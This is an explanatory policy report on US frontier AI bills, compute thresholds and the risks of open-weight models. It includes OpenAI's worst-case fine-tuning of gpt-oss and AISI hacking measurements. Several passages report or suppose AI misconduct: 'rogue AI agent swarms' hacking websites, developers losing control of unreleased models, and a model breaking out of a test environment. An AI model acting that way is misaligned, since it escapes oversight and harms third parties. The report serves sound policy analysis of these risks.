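The bill also did not require anyone to make the findings public, although Blumenthal said that it would provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. The tests would have been classified, and the bill required reports only to developers and Congress. Members of Congress could have chosen to release the findings.

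### Which models the threshold would have caught

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, shows roughly where the line falls. Consider a model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is less than a fifth of the threshold, so S. 2938 would not have applied. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens would have been covered:

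6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The larger model would cross the line after about 33 trillion tokens.

A model's total number of weights can overstate its training compute. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights to process each token, so the formula should count only those weights. A model with a trillion weights that used 50 billion of them at a time could train on 40 trillion tokens with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It would have twice as many weights as the covered model above but use a tenth of the compute.

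Better training methods cause a more lasting problem because, as Biometric Update noted, they can greatly increase ability without a matching rise in compute. If they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a developer could match the 1.2 × 10^26 model a year later with 6 × 10^25 operations. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the developer would have no obligations to the government.

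Developers can also improve a model's results after training, without adding to the compute used in training, by letting it work for longer on each question or by running many copies together. Specialised models are another gap because S. 2938 had only one threshold, and a small model that could help design a virus would have fallen below it. Biden's order had a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

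The threshold was easy to work out in advance, and it kept the number of regulated companies small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed the threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

A better design would have used compute to decide which developers had to notify the government, and short capability tests to decide which models needed closer study. This would have required more staff, but it would have caught an efficient and dangerous model that a compute threshold alone would miss.

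### Cruz's alternative: waivers

Nineteen days before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Cruz introduced one that would have loosened federal regulation instead. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) describes a 41-page bill under which the White House science office would have run a "regulatory sandbox". In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily suspends or changes a rule for a company so that it can try something new.

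Cruz explained the process at a hearing on the day he introduced the bill, and Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules* gives further details:

1. A company identifies a federal rule that obstructs its work and asks the science office to waive or modify it. The company must describe the benefits of its system and how it will reduce risks to health, safety or consumers.
2. The agencies responsible for the rule have 90 days to object.
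3. If the government agrees, the company signs a written agreement that makes it responsible for reducing those risks. The waiver lasts two years.
4. The company can seek extensions, up to a total of ten years.
5. The science office reports to Congress each year on the waivers and their results.

According to Legisletter's *S. 2750*, the office would have had a year to start the programme, which would have ended 12 years later. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council among its supporters, and says more than 50 countries have used sandboxes for financial services. That record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from one industry, where a failed experiment usually harms customers' finances rather than their health.

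Cruz said a sandbox was "not a free pass", because companies would still have to obey other laws. The annual reports could also have shown Congress which rules were out of date. The weak point was that the science office, then under Kratsios and responsible for promoting American AI, would also have run the programme that exempted AI companies from rules meant to protect the public. The agencies' right to object was therefore an important safeguard.

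Cruz's bill had little direct bearing on frontier testing, because in September 2025 there was no federal testing rule to waive. It mattered more for products that already had a regulator, such as medical software. It could probably have coexisted with Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because Cruz proposed waivers from agency regulations, while Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to put their deployment ban in a statute.

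Other bills in 2025 relied on people outside government to expose or punish bad conduct. In May, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI workers from retaliation if they reported dangers. In July, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced one on the personal data and creative work that companies use to train AI. In September, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed letting people sue developers for harm caused by AI products. These measures could complement testing, because a whistleblower can reveal a problem that a company hid from its testers, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to fix problems even when officials aren't monitoring it.

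### The case for a legal duty

Supporters' main argument was that developers have too much to gain from an early release to be trusted to check their own models. Blumenthal said companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing, FedScoop reported in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. A developer that tests carefully also risks losing customers to one that does not, and requiring every competitor to take part in testing would reduce that disadvantage.

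In 2025 the evidence for this argument was weaker than the theory, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to government testing. But other developers had not, and a legal duty would have applied to them immediately, whereas the next voluntary agreements came only in May 2026.

Another argument was that Congress needed data to write sensible rules. S. 2938 was designed partly as an experiment, so that lawmakers could learn from several years of tests which dangers were real. This is a strong argument for requiring participation even if the tests have no pass mark. It also answers the complaint that Congress knew too little to legislate.

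Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that if developers were right to predict that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needed to take oversight seriously. A developer can reject this argument only by playing down its technology or showing that it can manage the danger alone.

Events in 2026 gave supporters better evidence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a September letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Later that week, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The groups argued that voluntary transparency would go only as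 far as companies allowed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

The groups also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of models they had not yet released. A test just before release comes too late to prevent such a loss of control. S. 2938 would have required developers to participate from the start of training, but its ban applied only when they gave outsiders access. A company could have kept using a dangerous model internally as long as it cooperated with the testers.

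Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company. The social media precedent explains the urgency that many members felt, but it does little to show which kind of test would work.

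### The case against it

Opponents most often cited competition with China. Cruz warned that if China won the AI race, the world risked an order built on surveillance and coercion. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* reported that the White House also thought regulation could weaken the United States against China.

This objection to S. 2938 holds only if testing would have delayed releases noticeably and the delay would have mattered. The bill did not require a developer to wait for a result, and British and American testers had already managed to test OpenAI's o1 before its release. The bill also had no exemption for foreign developers, so a Chinese company offering a covered model to Americans would have faced the same condition, although the government might have struggled to collect the fine. The objection is much stronger if "participate" means waiting for an overworked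 department to finish testing, but a time limit would have mostly resolved that problem.

Opponents also pointed to cost. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the regulation AI leaders were asking for would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not "smother American innovation".

A testing duty alone was unlikely to bankrupt a developer, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, that training uses 40 percent of that capacity, and that an hour on the chip costs $2. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Ten full-time technical staff to work with the government would cost $3.5 million a year at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, or 2.5 percent of the cost of that run. Lost sales from a long delay could cost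 far more, so the length of the tests matters more to a developer than the cost of staff.

Testing would also have cost the government money, and S. 2938 provided none. Based on IFP's estimates for CAISI, the cost would have been tens of millions of dollars a year, a small sum for the federal government. But if Congress had required testing without funding it, developers would have had to join a programme that could not test their models properly.

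In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that a testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test. It was discussing a proposed framework that gave CAISI a similar role, and said the agency would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It suggested that with about five developers to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

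The tests were immature. Daniel Ho of Stanford University said that testing before deployment was "important, but it is not enough", and wanted developers to report harmful events after release too. S. 2938 had no standing system for such reports. According to Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favours independent verifiers, argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. The British and American testers of o1 had warned against treating their results as proof of safety.

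These are good reasons not to fix a pass mark in a statute, since a flawed test could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. They are weaker reasons to oppose mandatory participation, because tests improve when testers can study more models. S. 2938 would have given the people running its programme access to every frontier model in the country.

The fear of licensing was better founded. S. 2938 did not create the prior approval that Cruz and Altman had attacked at the May hearing, but it required the energy secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year. Opponents could reasonably see the bill as a first step, because once a department is testing every model, Congress can make passing a condition of release with a short amendment.

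The industry had not always opposed licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models before politicians became more worried about overregulation. A licence can protect the public, but it also gives officials discretion over a valuable product and can protect established companies from new competitors. The objection to official discretion lost some force in June 2026, when officials removed Anthropic's models from the market without any licensing law.

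Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position between the two sides in 2025. He wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and publish plans for managing risk before release. This would have cost less than government testing and avoided disputes over a pass mark, but outsiders would still have had to trust the companies to test properly.

### What became of the bills

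The Senate sent S. 2938 to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and he had made clear that he opposed this kind of regulation. His own SANDBOX Act went to the same committee on 10 September 2025, and Legisletter lists no later action on it.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal tried to bypass the committee by asking congressional leaders for a vote. By then their proposal was competing with several others. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill to require an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the three had a timetable for a vote.

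A group of senators was also negotiating a broader bill in private. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. One side might have accepted this preemption in exchange for the federal safety powers. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

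The House did more work in committee but got no further. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his continued opposition to regulation as a reason consensus was so hard to reach.

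Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim edits Transformer, a newsletter that favours stronger AI rules. Still, a leaked draft is better evidence of the law a company wants than its general statements in favour of regulation.

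### Three proposals in late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for frontier models that were under consideration by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The power to block models is the main difference from S. 2938. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

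| | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition of release | Participation in testing | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
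| Power to block a dangerous model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four other members on 23 July 2026, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It set duties according to the developer's size. These included risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

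The original bill would have let a secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December. Letting stronger state laws stand may have made the bill more acceptable to Democrats, but it removed the part that offered Republicans the most.

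The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three. Independent organisations would check developers, but the government would not set binding safety standards. Freedman had welcomed the original version, arguing that a competitive market of verifiers could adapt faster than fixed rules. That is plausible if the verifiers answer to the government for their mistakes. But if developers can choose and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one.

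#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing here too. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

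A model that needs a licence stays off the market until an official approves it, while a power to block lets a model go on sale unless an official intervenes. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under the MONITOR Act and might let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act. CAISI's small budget and unstable leadership make both risks serious.

#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs said the act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy made a case that a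 conservative could support, saying that developers would get clear rules and an outside check, and states could keep their own safeguards.

The government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. This would close the gap in S. 2938, whose ban did not apply to internal use. A model can do serious damage even if the company never releases it, for example by breaking out of a test environment and attacking other systems.

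Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability matters most when tests miss a danger, because it gives developers a reason to look for it themselves.

Under the draft, CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capability, because officials can count chips and computing time but have no agreed scale for how capable a model is.

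The draft's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. S. 2938 would have given the Energy Department only 90 days to set up its programme, although that programme was far simpler and did not require the department to write standards.

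Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which would give them the committee chairs that Cruz and other Republicans had used to decide which bills moved forward. Democrats would still need 60 Senate votes to pass most legislation, and Trump could veto it.

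## Why did the White House back open-weight models, and what are the risks?

The White House backed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 because it expected them to help American startups and researchers and to spread American technology abroad. Evidence since then supports the practical benefits better than the hope of influence abroad. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or fix the copies that other people hold. OpenAI tested its own open model in 2025 and found that releasing it added little danger, though open models have since become much better at hacking.

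### What the Action Plan argued and proposed

The Plan's text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy kept in a database of AI policies, makes four separate claims for open models:

- Startups can adapt them freely and do not have to depend on the company behind a closed model.
- Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside supplier.
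- Academics need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.
- Open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The Plan wants the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

The Plan leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and gives the government only the task of creating a supportive environment. Its section on open models does not mention misuse.

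Two of the section's five recommendations concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models. The Plan called for technology companies to contribute more to NAIRR and for a small permanent operation to run what was still a pilot. Another recommendation was for Kratsios's office to publish a new national plan for AI research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was to hold meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

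The most unusual measure was a financial market for computing power. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a newsletter post by a co-author of one of the submissions to the White House, explains that a laboratory that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit to them for two or three years. At $2 per chip-hour, two years would cost about $35 million, while the same chips for three weeks would cost about $1 million. In a spot market, a laboratory that needed only three weeks could buy them at the current price. In a forward market, it could fix a price now for chips it would use later.

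Such a market would make training cheaper for all small developers, including those that keep their weights private, but it would not give anyone a reason to publish their models. According to Interconnects, American companies released few open models mainly because they earned little from doing so, and none of the five measures paid them to release more.

FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that the Plan also did not encourage federal agencies, a possible source of demand, to use open models themselves. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, had suggested in 2023 that the government could support open-source technology through its purchasing rules.

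### How DeepSeek R1 changed the debate

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost.

American officials had worried that publishing American weights would hand useful technology to China. Once the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open model, keeping American weights private could no longer stop people elsewhere from getting one. Supporters of openness could now argue that the real choice was between American and Chinese open models. Trump called DeepSeek's progress a "wake-up call" for American industry. Within two weeks of the release, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

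The supporters had different interests. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, who called R1 "a profound gift to the world", fund startups that would save money by not paying a closed supplier. Sacks and Krishnan had both come to the White House from venture capital. Academic and non-profit researchers wanted models whose internals they could study. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told FedScoop that the administration had made the "right call" and that American open models would extend the country's influence over technical standards. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models as well as to closed developers, joined the campaign later and was among 25 technology companies that signed a public letter in July 2026 (Prior, 2026).

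The White House also had reasons other than R1 to back open models. The government had received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for advice on the Plan, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists support for open models among the suggestions the government adopted. The Commerce Department had also declined to recommend restrictions on open models in 2024, six months before R1.

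The political reaction to R1 was far out of proportion to its early commercial use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, Chinese models from the summer of 2026, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's products so profitable. The alarm was still reasonable as a forecast, because Chinese developers went on to lead in open models.

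### Why an open release is different

The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. People still trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, but the developer can respond when it finds out.

An open release removes most of these options. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less money and skill than building a new one. A user can then run the altered model privately, where the developer cannot monitor it, and share it with others.

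A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can shut down.

The size of a model limits who can misuse it. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many users rent from commercial data centres that can cut them off. This obstacle does not last long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

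### Marginal risk and the 2024 Commerce study

Most arguments about open weights depend on what people compare them with. If an open model explains something dangerous that is already in a library book, publishing it adds little danger. Marginal risk is the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

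The NTIA report made marginal risk central to federal policy. Biden's 2023 order had asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and NTIA received 332 public comments before it published its conclusions in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines. The risk also had to come from future releases and go beyond that of weights people could already download.

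NTIA found no model, open or closed, that gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It thought the extra cybersecurity risk was unclear, and expected the main near-term effect to be on scams such as fake emails. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out future restrictions. It therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, including by restricting access. It wanted officials to measure, among other things, how long open models took to match closed ones.

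NTIA's conclusion was reasonable for mid-2024, but it is about models that are long out of date. The agency warned that its study offered little insight into future releases. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may emerge only after the model is already public.

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time also has a flaw, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models appear in succession, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the previous one. Officials would be unlikely to block any single release over two points, but together the ten add 20. NTIA partly anticipated this problem when it wrote that the existence of one unsafe open model did not make it wise to publish another.

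### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI applied the idea before it released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused dangerous requests, which indicates little about a model that users can retrain.

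The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model further until it refused almost no unsafe requests, which had little effect on its general ability. They then made one version as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models.

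OpenAI's internal safety policy classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices real help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, so the retrained model would probably be below it too if it did no better than o3.

In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The public version scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the retrained version beat the rough expert baseline of 20 percent, which shows why refusals are a poor measure of what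 a model can do.

Every version scored below o3 in hacking. Retraining raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them, which would be impractical for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

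OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but the design was much stronger than a test of refusals, and the researchers published results unfavourable to the company. For example, they found that halving the amount of some biology material in the training data had no substantial effect on what the model could do. They did not retrain the Chinese models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. However, their training data was limited, and an attacker who trained the model on more biology texts might have achieved more.

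The tests therefore support the decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025, but do not show that later open releases would be as safe. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model. They expected even small open models might one day reach "High".

### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay before open models catch up with closed ones gives defenders a chance to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, its developer can let trusted companies repair their systems before an open model can find the same kind of flaw.

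*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to problems for someone with ten years' experience. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

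The testers also gave the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the models would probably have done worse against a well-protected company. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. A long run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the comparable closed models.

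Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. Its estimates and AISI's measure different things in different ways, so they do not form a single trend.

| Published | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

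AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its own method the gap had narrowed. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 tests, found the gap was smallest around the release of R1. It put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide, but even the longest of these estimates is under a year.

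Open models can already do some dangerous things, even if closed models are better. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's researchers had found much weaker hacking abilities in gpt-oss.

AISI said some of the largest jumps it had seen came from two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match those two between August and November. AISI warned that it could not predict this from its results, since open developers might not manage the same jump.

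The lag also affects how to calculate marginal risk. When anyone can use a powerful closed model, an open model of equal ability adds only the harm that the closed model's safeguards would have prevented. If the developer or the government restricts access to the closed model, as happened with Mythos, most attackers have no equivalent to use, so an open release adds much more risk than a comparison of test scores would suggest.

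### Do the four claims hold up?

Open models make users less dependent on suppliers. When export controls took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, customers who had built products on them had to find replacements. No one could have cut off customers running their own copy of an open model. AISI also counts it as a benefit that the provider cannot change or retire an open model someone is already using. Users still depend on chips and on someone choosing to publish the next model. In July 2025, most startups that adapted open models were using Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Interconnects. Users who became less dependent on American suppliers therefore often relied on a Chinese one for future versions.

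The claim about sensitive data is also sound, but limited. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to an AI company. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives similar reasons for wanting open models in its laboratories, and adds that these models still need access controls and audit logs. But a developer can give an organisation its own copy of the weights without releasing them publicly, as OpenAI had already done for the national laboratories. A small clinic could not negotiate such a deal, so public release matters most to organisations without bargaining power.

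Research is a good reason to release model weights openly. Scientists who study how a model works internally need to examine and change its weights, which they cannot do by sending it questions over the internet. Some of AISI's safety research depends on this access. Developers could instead share weights only with approved researchers, an option NTIA described, but then the developers would choose who studies their products. The Plan's argument also mentions training data, which most open-weight releases do not include. Interconnects therefore called for fully open models and warned that academics could otherwise study models that no longer resembled the best ones.

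People also disagree over whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated. He argues that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its methods in a week, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos has the better argument on hacking wherever organisations are slow to install updates, and the Firefox result shows that attackers may not need to wait for a fix to reach users.

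The "geostrategic" claim has the least evidence behind it. Its supporters expect foreign companies to build their products around American models and come to prefer American technology. But anyone with the weights can change a model's behaviour, as Microsoft did with a DeepSeek model, and so remove any American values its developer put into it. Rivals can also download American models and learn from them.

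The United States did not gain the lead that the Plan called for. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141, while a Qwen model released eleven days earlier scored about 146, although the margins of error overlap. In September 2026, Hedlin wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese.

Hedlin still thinks the United States should compete, because if it withdrew, people would download Chinese models and American researchers would lose the chance to spread safeguards that are harder to remove. This is a better argument than the one about values, because a ban on American releases would do little to keep dangerous open models from attackers as long as Chinese companies kept publishing them. It is weaker for a model well ahead of every other open model, since an American company would be giving attackers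 something they could not get elsewhere.

### What happened to the Plan's measures

The NAIRR made the clearest progress. Its pilot began in January 2024 and had been due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations centre. Bruch (2026) reported that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would receive $35 million over five years to run it. According to the NSF, the operations centre will manage the programme's website and coordinate the organisations that contribute computing power, data and models.

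This should help many researchers with small projects, but it will not produce a leading American open model. The award is $7 million a year and pays mainly for coordination and support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train gpt-oss-120b, about a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold in the testing bills. If chips cost $2 an hour and ran at 40 percent of capacity, that training run alone would cost almost $7 million. Interconnects warned in 2025 that if the government spread computing power across every university, no single group would have enough to train a strong model.

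The budget law of July 2025 made computing slightly cheaper by letting companies treat AI training costs as research expenses. Interconnects noted that this largely helps big companies, which have more tax to save.

The administration's interest in open weights was uneven after that. In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy that named 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages. The White House described the lists as incomplete, and the president's science office still had to produce a separate AI plan, which could address open weights.

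The Energy Department went further than the Action Plan had asked. On 7 August 2026 it invited companies and universities to help it produce open-weight models for science (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee AI says it will lead development of the first one, with help from scientists at the national laboratories. The government is now helping to make an open model as well as encouraging people to use them, which addresses a gap in the Plan.

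A model for scientists may not compete with GLM or Kimi for ordinary business use. Hedlin proposed that the government promise to pay American developers once they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thought this would take tens of billions of dollars. It would directly address the problem that developers earn little from weights they give away, but it would cost roughly a thousand times as much as the NAIRR centre.

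## How can safety rules apply to a model anyone can download?

Some safety rules require a company to monitor, correct or withdraw its model after release, which it cannot do for copies of the weights that other people hold. Rules for open-weight models therefore have to apply mainly before publication, or to the people who later alter the model.

California faced this problem before Congress did. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on large AI models. Under a draft on LegiPlex, developers without an exemption would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of a model before they could start training it. A developer that published its weights could not comply if a shutdown had to cover every copy. If it had to cover only the copies the developer controlled, the developer could comply, but everyone else's copies would keep running.

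### A worked case under S. 2938

S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, would have covered a model with 500 billion weights, trained using about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, whose developer planned to publish the weights.

The U.S. Senate bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". The bill does not define "open-source", so a company might argue that releasing only a model's weights, without the code or training data, does not count. That argument would probably fail, because a download takes the model out of the company's custody whatever the release is called.

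The company would have had to join the Energy Department's testing programme, but could then have published the model even if the tests went badly. This weakness in the bill matters more for open models, because neither the developer nor Congress could withdraw the model after a bad report.

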